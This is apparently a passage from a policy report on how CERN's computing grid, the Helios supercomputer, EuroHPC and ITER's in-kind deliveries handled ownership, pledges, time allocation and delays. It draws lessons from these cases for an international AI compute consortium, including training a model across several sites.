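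Contributors to CERN experiments keep title to their equipment, which makes joining easier. A university can add a component by signing a legally non-binding memorandum and listing the component, without giving away anything taxpayers paid for. CERN can host many experiments without becoming responsible for disposing of all their equipment, and it gets its floor space back when they end.

Institutes that contribute equipment to CERN keep title to it but cannot take it back until the experiment is over, so their ownership seems largely nominal. That is probably why the system works. Keeping title suited the institutes' accountants, and giving up the right to withdraw equipment early protected the experiment. CERN also has the equipment on its own site, which must matter more than the wording of Article 6.12.

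Institutes have also had little reason to take their equipment back. A detector component is made to fit one place in one detector, so it is worth little elsewhere, and an institute that withdrew it would lose access to the experiment its scientists had spent years preparing. Even the Russian case was not a hard test of the arrangement, because CERN ended the relationship and neither account mentions an institute asking for its equipment back.

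This arrangement would be harder to maintain with AI chips. A state that had lent 10,000 chips could use them at home the week after it got them back, or sell them, and would be most tempted to do so when chips were scarce and the joint project needed them most. A consortium that let members keep title would need a binding promise like the one in Article 6.12, with a fixed term, and would be much safer if the chips were on a site the owner did not control. If the owner keeps the machines in its own territory, as Russia did with the computing centers that served CERN's experiments, the other members can rely only on the promise.

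## How states already share computers

CERN's own computers cannot store and process all the data from the Large Hadron Collider, so computers in other countries share the work. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), the network that links them, has more than 140 sites in over 40 countries (Litmaath, 2026, *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*).

States have shared computers in two other ways that an AI consortium could copy. Europe supplied a supercomputer called Helios to a fusion research center in Japan, and European states now buy supercomputers together through an EU body called EuroHPC.

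### The computing grid for CERN's experiments

Each center in the grid buys, owns and runs its own machines on its own site. For example, Dewhurst (2026) reported in April that the main British center had recently bought 64 storage servers, which together hold about 57 petabytes. The center also bought 55 petabytes of magnetic tape.

Countries contribute to the grid by pledging to make a stated amount of computing capacity available for a stated period, while keeping the machines themselves. For the start of 2025, Canada's TRIUMF laboratory pledged 163,500 units of processing power, 18.6 petabytes of disk and 56.1 petabytes of tape to the ATLAS experiment, according to WLCG's pledge records.

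The grid measures processing capacity in HS23, a unit based on how much work a machine can do. Like ITER's unit of account, which is based on what a component should cost to make, it makes different contributions comparable. Counting processors would be a poor guide to capacity, because one center may have new ones while another has six-year-old ones. A benchmark program runs samples of the experiments' own software on a machine and combines the speeds into a single score. A two-processor server from a few years ago scores roughly 1,000, so a country that pledged 50,000 HS23 could supply about 50 of those servers, or 25 of a model that was twice as fast.

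#### Tiers and yearly pledges

The grid has three main tiers. An early draft of its founding agreement, the LCG Collaboration's *Memorandum of Understanding for Collaboration in the Deployment and Exploitation* (2004), describes what each was meant to do:

- **Tier 0** is CERN itself, which records the raw data and sends it to the regional centers.
- **Tier 1** centers keep master copies of data for the lifetime of the collider, reprocess them and provide support around the clock.
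- **Tier 2** centers mainly run simulations, and have weaker duties to store data and upgrade their equipment.

Small countries can share a Tier 1 center. Several Nordic sites run one together and coordinate it through a joint committee, according to NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility Annual report 2025*.

Losing one large center would noticeably reduce an experiment's computing capacity. The CMS experiment has seven Tier 1 centers, and the one at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow supplies about a tenth of what CMS needs at that level, according to WLCG (2025). It provides around 19,000 processor cores, 14 petabytes of disk and 25 petabytes of tape. If it left, CMS would have to find that capacity elsewhere, but the other six centers already do the same kind of work.

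Countries make new pledges every year. The experiments estimate their needs, and a scrutiny group reviews the estimates and recommends how much equipment the centers should buy. The group based its advice for 2025 on the collider's planned running schedule (C-RSG, 2024). Each country then decides what to offer. The deadline for 2027 pledges was September 14, 2026, according to the minutes of a WLCG management meeting.

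Plans can change after the centers have placed their orders. In 2024 CERN brought forward four weeks of proton collisions from 2025, so the grid needed about 30 petabytes of tape earlier than expected. Campana (2024), who led the grid project, was confident there would be enough tape because the funding agencies had supported the change. By then the centers had also installed the hardware they had promised for 2024.

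#### Service levels

A pledge of capacity is worth little if the machines are often unavailable, so the memorandum also sets service levels. WLCG's *Problem Response Time and Availability targets* lists these for Tier 1 centers:

| Service | Maximum response time if the service stops | Target availability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting data from CERN while the accelerator is running | 12 hours | 99% |
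| Other essential services, during prime hours | 2 hours | 98% |
| Other essential services, outside prime hours | 24 hours | 97% |

When the collaboration revised the annexes to the memorandum in May 2024, it had about 20 years of overdue changes to make, according to WLCG (2024). It removed a lot of obsolete text but left the required service levels unchanged. The grid's review committees regularly praise it for meeting the experiments' needs, according to WLCG's own strategy document.

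#### When a center misses its pledge

The 2004 draft was explicitly not legally binding. Centers would pay their own costs and make their "best efforts" to provide the promised services, as far as their funding allowed. The signed memorandum may differ in detail, but the draft is a good guide to what the negotiators intended.

The draft required the collaboration to report each year how much capacity each center had pledged, how much it had made available and how much the experiments had used. Only the capacity made available would count as the center's contribution. The collaboration would also report what the same service would have cost to provide at CERN, so that governments could compare contributions.

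If a shortfall left the experiments without enough capacity, a board of funding agencies would decide whether to ask other centers for more or make the experiments cut their requests. Centers were not fined for shortfalls. The main pressure on a center is probably publicity. WLCG's *New MoU Preparation* explains that every site enters the grid's monitoring, accounting and reliability reports as soon as it signs the memorandum.

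The draft was much stricter about data than about processors. A center could not reduce its pledged storage until it had arranged to move the affected data elsewhere. If it left the grid, it had to keep the data accessible for at least 12 months after it stopped providing other services. This makes sense because another center can rerun a lost calculation but can't reproduce lost collision data.

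#### Falling pledges and rising prices

A country can also avoid missing a pledge by promising less. The University of Bern cut its pledge for April 2026 to 1,000 HS23, or roughly one server, according to UniBE (2026). It had about 8,000 processor cores online and was preparing as many again, but its staff were having trouble keeping the cluster stable. Bern could easily meet such a small pledge, so comparing pledges with deliveries would not reveal the problem. One would have to compare pledges with what the experiments had requested.

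Prices are a wider problem. What ALICE-USA (2026) called a "budget and AI price disaster" disrupted the 2026 plan of American centers serving the ALICE experiment, but they still intended to install new processors to meet their pledges.

The grid's planners used to assume that the same money would buy 15 percent more capacity each year. They now expect yearly gains of about 10 percent for processors and tape and 5 percent for disk, give or take five percentage points (Letts and Di Girolamo, *WLCG Technical Coordination*, 2025). After five years, a fixed budget would buy twice as much disk with yearly gains of 15 percent, but only 28 percent more with gains of 5 percent. Physicists are competing with AI companies for some parts, and a consortium that relied on yearly pledges of AI hardware would be even more exposed to that competition.

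### Helios, a European computer in Japan

Helios came out of the dispute over where to build ITER. In 2004 the negotiators could not agree on whether to build it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in northern Japan. Europe got the reactor, and in return Europe and Japan agreed to contribute €339 million each to other fusion projects in Japan, known as the Broader Approach, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). One was a research center at Rokkasho, which was to have a supercomputer for simulating fusion experiments.

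#### Who supplied what

Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency for ITER, was responsible for the computer, but France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, bought and paid for it as a voluntary contributor. The CEA also provided operation and maintenance. Clement Lorenzo (2022) reports in *The Role of HPC in Broader Approach Activities in Fusion* that Europe received credit of 98.2 thousand units of account, a measure specific to the Broader Approach. Japan provided the building, cooling, electricity and user support.

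The preparations began in September 2007. Experts from both sides spent about two years working out the specification, and the two agencies signed the Procurement Arrangement for the hardware in April 2010. The CEA then ran a tender in which bidders had to commit to how fast their machine would run four real fusion programs, two European and two Japanese. This is a sensible way to buy a computer, because a machine that scores well on a standard test can still be slow at the work its users need.

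The CEA signed a contract with the French manufacturer Bull at the end of March 2011, a few weeks after the earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan. The disaster delayed Japanese deliveries, but Helios passed its acceptance tests in December and began operating on schedule in January 2012. It had 4,410 linked computers with 70,560 processor cores and ranked 12th in the world that June.

Europe had held back part of its budget in case the new center lacked something important. After a year of smooth operation, the two sides agreed to spend the money on accelerators, processors that speed up certain calculations. An AI consortium might want a similar reserve, since it would have to specify its hardware years before it knew exactly what it needed.

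#### Who owned it

The general rule of the Broader Approach was like ITER's. European components became the property of the Japanese agency once it and the project leader had accepted them on site. But the *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* made an exception for supercomputers, leaving their delivery and any transfer of ownership to a steering committee that had equal numbers from both sides and decided by consensus.

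Europe retained ownership of Helios while it was running, according to *The Activities of IFERC Computational Simulation Centre and Simulation Researches* (Nakajima, Ishii and colleagues, 2015). This was probably convenient, because Bull's staff maintained and upgraded the machine under a European contract. But ownership gave Europe little physical control, because Japan supplied the building and the power.

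Europe and Japan also shared the center's management, with a leader from the European side and a deputy from the Japanese side. Bull's staff ran the machine. Staff supplied by Japan helped users from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. Japanese time, so that Europeans could reach them during part of their own working day.

#### How they divided the time

A committee of five Europeans and five Japanese allocated 80 percent of the machine's time, which it had to divide equally between Europe and Japan. Two reviewers, one from each side, read each proposal for the committee. Each side's agency allocated another 10 percent of the time under its own rules.

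In the cycle that began in December 2014, researchers asked for 107.7 million node-hours, but the machine could deliver only 36.6 million. A node-hour is an hour's use of one of the machine's linked computers. From past experience, the committee expected some projects not to use all their time, so it agreed to allocate 25 percent more than the machine's capacity, or about 45.8 million node-hours. The joint pool received 36.6 million and each agency received 4.58 million.

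Europe and Japan split the joint pool equally, so each got about 18.3 million node-hours. But Europe had 398 users in that cycle and Japan had 140, so the average Japanese user had nearly three times as much time as the average European. The two governments had contributed equally to the Broader Approach and evidently cared more about equal shares than about equal time for each scientist. Users on both sides typically used 80 to 90 percent of the machine's capacity. By the end they had produced 639 peer-reviewed papers, according to Fusion for Energy's *The sunset of “Helios”*.

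#### What happened afterwards

Helios took more than four years to prepare and then ran for five, shutting down at the end of 2016. A similar schedule would be a serious problem for AI, because by the time a consortium had agreed on its chips, better ones might well be on sale.

On February 13, 2017, Fusion for Energy transferred ownership of the remaining parts to QST, the Japanese institute that is also Japan's ITER agency. QST rebuilt them into a smaller machine called Selene, which started normal operation that April, according to *六ヶ所研計算機について* (Yagi, 2017). QST planned to replace Selene in June 2018 and lowered the new machine's minimum specification because the prices of the main parts were rising. European researchers moved to Marconi, a supercomputer in Italy.

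Each side replaced Helios with its own computer and apparently set aside a small part of it, about 0.2 petaflops, for joint projects. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and Japan's new machine had 4.3 petaflops.) The two sides discussed a joint successor for 2022 or 2023. Two Japanese institutes jointly manage the computer that has been running at Rokkasho since July 2025, according to the Japanese nuclear industry association JAIF.

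Neither side seems to have broken a major promise over Helios, so the remedies, which were weak, were never tested. If circumstances changed, either side could propose a different allocation of contributions, as long as the totals stayed in balance. They could settle disputes only by talking. That was probably enough, because both partners needed ITER to succeed.

### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

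EuroHPC comes closest to what people usually mean by a shared AI supercomputer. It is a joint undertaking, the same legal form as Fusion for Energy, and combines money from the EU and individual states. Its current rules date from a 2021 regulation, which the EU has since amended for AI.

#### Joint purchase and ownership

EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines and pays up to half of their purchase price and operating costs. The host country pays the rest, alone or with a consortium of other countries. For mid-range machines, EuroHPC pays up to 35 percent of the purchase price and shares ownership with the host. National computing centers run both kinds of machine.

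JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, is the largest of these computers so far. It cost about €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It has around 24,000 Nvidia chips of a kind companies use to train AI models.

The 2021 regulation lets EuroHPC transfer a high-end machine to the host, sell it or scrap it, starting five years after the machine passes its acceptance tests. A host that takes it over pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value. This avoids two difficulties that came up at ITER and CERN. The host does not receive a valuable asset for nothing when the project ends, and the other contributors do not have to work out how to take their parts home.

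#### Computing time

Funders of a EuroHPC machine receive computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid. If EuroHPC paid half the cost, it controls half of the time and offers it to users across Europe. The host or consortium controls the other half. In a consortium, a country that paid 10 percent of the total cost would receive about 10 percent of the time, which it could allocate under its own rules.

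This is simpler than ITER's system because the members contribute mostly cash, so they don't have to value a cooling system in units of account before deciding who may use the computer. It also treats large and small contributors alike, whereas an equal split worked for Helios only because its two partners contributed equally.

#### Countries outside the EU

Non-EU countries can join EuroHPC if they are associated with the EU research or digital programs that fund it. Norway and Türkiye are members, and the United Kingdom joined in 2024 but takes part only in activities that the research program funds. Only EU countries can host the machines, but other members can join a hosting consortium. Norway, for instance, helped pay for LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, and receives computing time on it.

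A non-EU member can therefore buy access but cannot host the hardware. This may not matter much for scientific computing. A government that contributed to a joint AI project might worry more, because the host and the EU could change the terms of access and it would have no machine of its own to use instead.

#### Missed payments

If states pay late or not at all, the European Commission can reduce, suspend or end the EU's own contribution to EuroHPC. This is a real sanction, which the grid's draft memorandum lacks, but it could also hurt the states that have paid. The more practical protection is that a country that contributes less to a machine has a weaker claim to use it.

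#### AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC now also buys machines specifically for AI. They are the core of its AI factories, centers that give researchers and companies computing time, data and technical help. EuroHPC had selected 19 of these centers by October 2025. Its sixth contract for an AI factory was for LUMI-AI, a machine that a consortium of countries will host at Finland's national computing center in Kajaani. The contract is worth €387.8 million, according to Kelly's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*.

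The EU's proposed AI gigafactories would each have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as JUPITER. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. Its call for expressions of interest drew 76 responses, covering 60 sites in 16 EU countries. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union amended the EuroHPC regulation so that EuroHPC could support the gigafactories.

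Ownership of the gigafactories would work differently, because the Commission wants companies to supply most of the capital. The public-private consortia that build them would presumably be the main owners, and governments would receive computing time in return for their funding. EuroHPC would be more like a large customer with special rights than an owner.

That arrangement would appeal to governments that cannot afford such facilities. But companies would want to sell the remaining capacity to the highest bidder. Because governments would be customers, they could not settle questions as they arose, as an owner can. Their contracts would need to state in advance how much time they could claim in an emergency, and whether they could stop the owners from selling the facility or letting in a particular customer.

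### What each arrangement can run

| | CERN's computing grid | Helios | EuroHPC's largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Each center | France's CEA, on behalf of Fusion for Energy | EuroHPC, with the host's co-funding |
| Who owns | Each center | Europe, then Japan from 2017 | EuroHPC, with possible transfer after five years |
| Where it stands | More than 140 sites | Rokkasho, Japan | A national center in an EU country |
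| How members divide use | By pledges to each experiment | Equal halves | In proportion to contributions |
| If a promise is missed | Others give more, or experiments ask for less | Consultation | The Commission can cut EU funding |

The grid works because physicists can divide their calculations into independent jobs. A computer in Canada can analyze one batch of collisions without needing results from a computer in Italy that is analyzing another. If the Canadian machine fails, another center can rerun the job. The connections between centers need to carry data in and results out, but the processors do not have to wait for each other.

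Training a large AI model, by contrast, usually involves thousands of chips that each process some of the training data and calculate how the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) should change. The chips combine their corrections before any of them starts the next step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Very fast connections inside a data center make this possible. Helios and the EuroHPC machines have such connections, though Helios would be far too small to train a leading AI model today.

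Suppose two distant countries train a model with 100 billion parameters, each using a complete copy, and the correction to each parameter takes up two bytes. After every step, each site has to send the other 200 gigabytes. The connection that Europe and Japan used for Helios and other large projects carried 10 gigabits per second, so sending that much would take 160 seconds. If the calculation for each step took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle about 94 percent of the time.

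#### Training across several sites

There are two ways around this. One is to build a much faster connection. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its data centers in 2023, using the ordinary method and its own network. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network linking AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training run. These companies own the sites and the network, and can fill the sites with matching equipment. States could in principle do the same, but they would first have to agree on the chips, the software and the schedule.

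The other way is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a few hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips that communicated every 500 steps did about as well as groups that communicated after every step. In the example above, the sites would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then exchange data for 160, so they would lose 3 percent of their time.

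The original DiLoCo models had at most 400 million parameters, but later experiments at Google extended the method to 10 billion. The startup Prime Intellect also trained a model of that size over the public internet in 2024, on up to 14 groups of eight chips on three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all were in the United States.

This is good evidence that distance alone does not prevent joint training, but weaker evidence that a group of states could train a leading model this way. Fourteen groups of eight chips make 112, while a gigafactory would have about 100,000. Problems that hardly matter at the smaller scale, such as one site being slower than the others or dropping out for a day, could become serious at the larger one.

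The size of each site still matters, because in these methods every site normally needs enough tightly linked chips to hold and train a complete copy of the model. Three or four large national clusters could plausibly work together, but a hundred university computer rooms could not work together efficiently, whatever their total capacity. The grid's pledge system would therefore need a minimum size for each site as well as a total for each country.

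Spreading training across countries also creates a security risk if every site has a complete copy of the model, because every host government then has physical access to one. If a group used sites in four countries so that none of them could shut the training down, all four would have a chance to copy the trained model.

Other AI work suits the grid much better. Running a finished model for many users, testing it and generating training data all divide easily into separate jobs. So does a large part of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Different sites can produce the attempts independently, although they need regular copies of the updated model. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers in many places. Since AI companies now use a lot of computing power for this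 kind of training, smaller national centers could be more useful to a joint project than a few years ago.

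## What in-kind delivery did to ITER's schedule, cost and quality

ITER's members planned in 2006 to build the machine in ten years. Twenty years later, workers have installed seven of the nine modules of its core, and full operation is still 13 years away. Some of the delay came from having seven members build the parts in separate factories, but it is hard to separate this from the effects of the pandemic, the switch to a new material for the inner wall, and the need for many components that no company had made before.

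### The successive plans

The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service with the schedule current in April 2014, as reported in *Fusion Energy* (2014), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). First plasma is when the machine first produces the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. Full operation means running it on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

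| Plan | Early milestone | Later milestone | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Construction complete in 2016 | First experiments in 2020 | $10 billion |
| As of April 2014 | First plasma in 2020 | Full operation in 2027 | No official figure |
| 2016 | First plasma in 2025 | Full operation in 2035 | $15.2 billion |
| 2024 | First plasma in 2034 | Full operation in 2039 | $20.4 billion |

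ITER's latest schedule revision, in 2024, delayed first plasma by nine years but full operation by only four. In a slide presentation, Becoulet described the 2016 plan as aiming for "any symbolic plasma experiment" as quickly as possible, with a good deal of assembly still to do afterwards. Under the 2024 plan, workers will install more of the machine before switching it on. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the new plan starts with fusion experiments using deuterium alone in 2035.

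#### What the cost figures include

The dollar totals in the table are estimates for the whole project, adjusted for inflation and converted from euros.

Other cost estimates differ so much that they must cover different things. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) repeats the trade news service NucNet's figure of €22 billion for the whole project. But *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors puts Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. The auditors' figure presumably includes more of Fusion for Energy's costs and more years of inflation, while totals for the whole project tend to value the other members' parts at agreed prices.

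The 2024 plan added an estimated €4.2 billion to what the EU and Fusion for Energy's other funders must pay, according to Science|Business' account of the auditors' findings, *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical*. The auditors doubted that Euratom could keep financing contributions of this size.

The American estimates count dollars that the Department of Energy expects to spend, so they show more directly how one member's bill can grow. GAO found that the estimate rose about 3.5-fold, from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2013, while the completion date slipped by 20 years. One reason for the higher estimate was that hardware became more expensive as engineers worked out the designs. An office within the department gave a higher range of $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement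 in ITER*.

#### The position in late 2026

The 2024 plan is holding so far. The project's schedule index divides the work completed by the work planned, and its cost index divides the planned cost of the completed work by its actual cost, so values above 1 mean the project is ahead of schedule or under budget. Both indices were above 1 for 2024 and 2025, according to ITER (2025), although Becoulet's slides put the 2024 schedule index at 0.99.

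Crews lowered the seventh of nine modules on November 25 and 26, 2026. It was the first they had to fit between two others, with 48 millimeters of clearance on each side at the tightest point. NucNet reported that the project was about six months ahead of the 2024 plan. The last two should be in place by the spring or early summer of 2027. Workers must then weld the nine vessel sectors into one sealed chamber.

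These achievements are real, but they are measured against a plan that is only two years old, and the ITER Council has been too optimistic before. In November 2017 it concluded that the project "remains on track for success", according to *ITER Update* (2017), a bulletin for American fusion researchers, but assembly stopped less than five years later.

### The vacuum vessel sectors

South Korea made four of the nine vessel sectors and Europe made five. Each is a 40-degree slice of the chamber, several stories high, and its edges have to line up with its neighbors' edges. The edges are beveled, or cut at a slope, to leave room for the weld. If a bevel is in the wrong place, the automatic welding tools can't make a sound joint.

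The first Korean sector reached the site in 2020. The bevels on the early sectors deviated from the drawings by more than the welding procedure allowed. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator declined to let welding start, because of these dimensions and concerns about radiation shielding and the load on the building. Crews still lowered a first module into the pit that May. The ITER Organization stopped sector assembly in September 2022 and later had the module removed and dismantled, according to the news site Mugglehead.

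Workers repaired the Korean sectors at ITER, mainly by building up metal on the edges and machining them to the right shape. European sector 5 was repaired at the supplier's factory before delivery. The other European sectors were still in production, so their manufacturers could correct them in the factory.

It is harder to establish who paid for the repairs. Because credit is fixed, repairs in a European factory did not add to the other members' bills, and the agency and its suppliers had to divide the cost. The Korean sectors had already arrived, so they were repaired on the ITER Organization's site. If South Korea's arrangement resembled the American one for diagnostics, its agency had to correct manufacturing defects free of charge for a limited time after acceptance. But the repairs took up time in the ITER Organization's assembly schedule, so the other members probably bore at least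 the cost of the delay.

#### Did the method cause the fault?

In-kind delivery contributed to the problem. The members divided one vessel between two producers on different continents, and the pieces had to fit together. The ITER Organization could not directly order a Korean factory to stop and remeasure, because its agreement was with the Korean Domestic Agency.

On the other hand, Mugglehead reports that all nine sectors had dimensional problems to some degree. Since the European sectors had the same kind of problem as the Korean ones, the difficulty of meeting the tolerances on a welded steel structure of this size is a more likely explanation than poor supervision of one supplier. A central buyer might have received nine bad sectors from a single supplier instead of four from one and five from another.

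European production was also slow. Fusion for Energy's suppliers won their contract in 2010 and delivered the first sector in October 2024, according to the agency's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). In early 2025 they found two severe faults in sector 9. Workers had to cut two extra openings in the outer shell to reach the faults, then make deep repairs to the welds. The agency judged that the faults could have disrupted the entire ITER schedule. It rearranged the remaining work to do more of it in parallel, and at the end of 2025 it still expected to deliver the sector on time in early 2026.

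Sector 9 differed from the early Korean sectors mostly in when suppliers found the faults. They found those in sector 9 while it was still in a factory with the right tools and people. Similar repairs to the early Korean sectors at ITER held up an assembly hall and everyone waiting to use it.

### The cracked cooling pipes

Thermal shields are steel panels between the warm vacuum vessel and the very cold superconducting magnets. Helium flows through pipes attached to the panels and keeps them at about minus 193 degrees Celsius, so little heat reaches the magnets. South Korea supplied the shields.

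A leak test in late 2021 first indicated a problem, and inspectors found cracks in the pipes in 2022. Chlorine left behind during manufacturing had corroded the steel near the welds. Engineers decided to replace the pipes rather than patch the cracks, because they could not assume that the undamaged pipes would last and nobody could reach them once the machine was closed.

India repaired seven sets of shields and South Korea made two new ones, Mugglehead reports. According to Becoulet's slides, workers fitted new pipes of a different grade of stainless steel, machined 2 millimeters off the panels to remove any corrosion, and polished the surface instead of applying the silver coating that the original design required. The ITER Organization also ordered new shields in case the repairs failed.

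The ITER Organization placed the repair order with an Indian company, so the money appears to have come initially from all members' cash contributions. How much of it South Korea later covered is unclear. Components delivered in 2020 would have been close to the end of a two-year repair period by the time engineers understood the cracks. Blame could also be disputed, because a Korean company had manufactured the shields but the ITER Organization owned the overall design, including the silver coating. A rule that makes the agency fix "manufacturing" defects is much easier to apply to a badly cut edge than to a chemical reaction between a specified material and a manufacturing process.

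The case against in-kind delivery is weaker for the shields than for the vessel. One member supplied all the shields, so there was no mismatch between producers. A closer inspection might have caught the chlorine, but a central buyer could have approved the same process. India's role slightly supports in-kind delivery, because the project could draw on industry in another member country.

Each module contains a vessel sector, its thermal shield and two large magnets, so crews had to take modules apart to repair either the bevels or the pipes. Sector installation resumed in April 2025, 31 months after it stopped. It isn't possible to say how much of that delay each fault caused.

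### Who could make a decision

In 2007, long before the defects, GAO warned that the United States had promised hardware without a complete design or a definitive estimate of its cost. It also said management challenges at the new ITER Organization could cause delays.

In 2014 GAO reported that the ITER Organization set the final designs and managed the international schedule, while each member managed the cost and schedule of its own components. The Department of Energy could not commit to a firm cost and completion date for the American components because both depended on an international schedule that it considered unreliable. That schedule in turn depended on when the members delivered their components, so no party could set a reliable date on its own.

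The Council had commissioned its own management assessment from a team led by William Madia, a former American laboratory director. The team delivered it in October 2013, calling for a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers and a quicker change of director-general. It also wanted the Council to align the interests of the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies. This last recommendation addressed a central problem of the in-kind system, since an agency could serve its own government's interests while making the work harder for everyone else. At a congressional hearing in 2014, Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council, conceded that "unquestionably ITER has had management problems", AIP reported.

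These assessments are useful because several people with different employers reached similar conclusions. But they do not separate the effects of in-kind delivery from those of other problems, such as too many senior managers and a slow change of leadership, which would have caused trouble even in an organization that bought everything itself.

#### The reforms

Bernard Bigot became director-general in March 2015 with an action plan that addressed the division of authority. The plan gave him more power to settle technical questions and put the heads of the Domestic Agencies on a joint executive board. The Reserve Fund for design changes dates from the same year. Staff from the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies also began working in joint teams on buildings and the vacuum vessel.

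The members have since moved some work to the ITER Organization. After the Council met in November 2025, the organization took over the rails that will hold the divertor, a set of components at the bottom of the chamber that removes heat and waste gas. Fusion for Energy will continue to design and buy the machines that install the divertor, but the machines will have their final tests together at an ITER facility.

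The ITER Organization also now monitors its schedule more closely. According to ITER, a dashboard introduced in 2026 shows managers 21 indicators, including possible delays, costs and safety.

The reforms made it easier to decide on a design change and pay for it, but they could do less about factory problems such as a chemical residue. Both major defects were found after 2015. The vessel contracts predated the reforms, however, so it would be unfair to judge the new system only on faults in components already in production.

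Designs still change after agencies have begun work. Fusion for Energy had two suppliers build prototypes of the pipe bundles that will carry cooling water to the blocks lining the chamber. The suppliers followed the ITER Organization's design and finished in mid-2025. The prototypes showed that the design needed significant changes, and the agency postponed two later purchases while it helped with the redesign. It was much better to find this out from prototypes than from the finished pipes, but an organization that designed and bought the pipes itself would not have had to coordinate the changes with a separate agency.

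The European Court of Auditors found a different weakness in its audit of Fusion for Energy's 2024 accounts. The agency tracked risks to the work reasonably well, but not broader ones such as the need to reorganize its staff for the new schedule. The 2024 plan moved the expected end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059, well beyond the agency's current term. Fusion for Energy accepted that it had to record these risks better. It added that the new plan would simplify the safety case and reduce some costs.

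### Late American money and Russian deliveries

At the end of fiscal year 2017, the United States owed $65 million in cash, roughly a tenth of what all the members paid in cash in 2023. The shortfall would have hurt an organization that needed the money for salaries and assembly, but it was small compared with a cost increase of several billion dollars.

The arrears also complicate the case against in-kind contributions, because the part of the American contribution that failed was the cash. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a longtime critic of ITER's management, had already tried to use the 2015 funding bill to end American participation, AIP reported. The hardware program survived, and the last American magnet module was finished in 2025. A project funded entirely by annual cash payments might have fared much worse over the decade.

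Even hardware that stays funded can arrive late. The American project office expects to complete its components in December 2035, a year after first plasma is scheduled. Presumably the machine can start without some of them.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. Despite European sanctions, Russia shipped a 9-meter-wide ring-shaped magnet from St. Petersburg in November 2022, and it reached the site in early 2023. Deliveries have continued since. IPR Library's *FYI* (2025), a news digest from an Indian fusion institute, lists an announcement of more Russian equipment from the state nuclear company Rosatom in November 2025.

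The sanctions do not seem to have caused a major delay to ITER so far. This is a considerable point in favor of the arrangement, particularly since CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, but it may also reflect a lack of alternatives. Euronews described a dilemma for Brussels, which wants Europe to be strong in fusion but still relies on Russian expertise and technology.

The risk remains because Russia has not finished its work. It is responsible for almost 40 percent of the first wall, and the project is still changing the wall's material. If relations broke down completely before Russia delivered its panels, another member would have to make them. The project's need for the panels gives Russia some leverage, but Russia has to keep delivering if it wants to use the machine.

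### Delays with other causes

According to ITER's annual report for 2023, the ITER Council gave four reasons for abandoning the 2016 plan: supply problems during the pandemic, slow manufacturing of first-of-a-kind components, difficulties assembling them, and the defects in the vessel sectors and shields. The Council did not list in-kind delivery, but it consists of the members that deliver in kind, so it may not be the best judge of whether in-kind delivery contributed. It accepted that the new plan "critically depends on the timely delivery of in-kind components".

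The change of wall material is the clearest example of an expense that in-kind delivery did not cause. The original design used beryllium, a toxic metal that the hot gas wears away fairly easily. In 2023 the project decided to replace it with tungsten, which lasts longer. The Department of Energy told the Congressional Research Service that the change would cost about $1 billion. A central purchaser that had chosen beryllium would have faced the same decision.

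Because members deliver the wall panels in kind, each member that makes them has to adopt the new tungsten armor. Europe has to supply 212 panels, each weighing about 1.5 tonnes. Its suppliers in Spain and France had already built factories and were making the underlying structures, and in 2025 the agency ordered small tungsten samples to test. Several teams must qualify a similar product, which costs more than doing it once but reduces the chance that one failure stops all production.

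Nuclear regulation also added work, because ITER had to satisfy the French regulator about welding, shielding and the strength of the building, whoever bought the components. ITER (2026) announced in June that the regulator had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. The exemption suggests that some of the earlier requirements were a poor fit for a fusion machine.

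Regulation and in-kind delivery can also make each other harder. A factory in South Korea or India has to meet rules that a French authority enforces. If an inspector wants better evidence that a weld is sound, the request may have to pass through the ITER Organization and a Domestic Agency before it reaches the welder.

### Comparison with the European Spallation Source and CERN

The European Spallation Source in Sweden gets about 30 percent of its construction in kind, far less than ITER. Construction began in 2014, and researchers were supposed to start using the facility in 2023, but in 2021 the project moved that date to 2027. The delay suggests that a complex facility can finish late even when most of it is bought with cash. It doesn't prove that in-kind deliveries were at fault, because the pandemic and technical difficulties also contributed, as they did at ITER. The facility's managers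 thought a 35 percent in-kind share was just about manageable. Their view is probably more informative than the dates, because they had to coordinate the deliveries themselves.

A contributed component also failed at CERN. On March 27, 2007, engineers were pressure-testing a set of focusing magnets in the tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider when the supports broke inside a magnet that Fermilab had designed and supplied. The test pushed the magnets harder in one direction along the beam than in the other, and the designers had left this uneven load out of their calculations. Several engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

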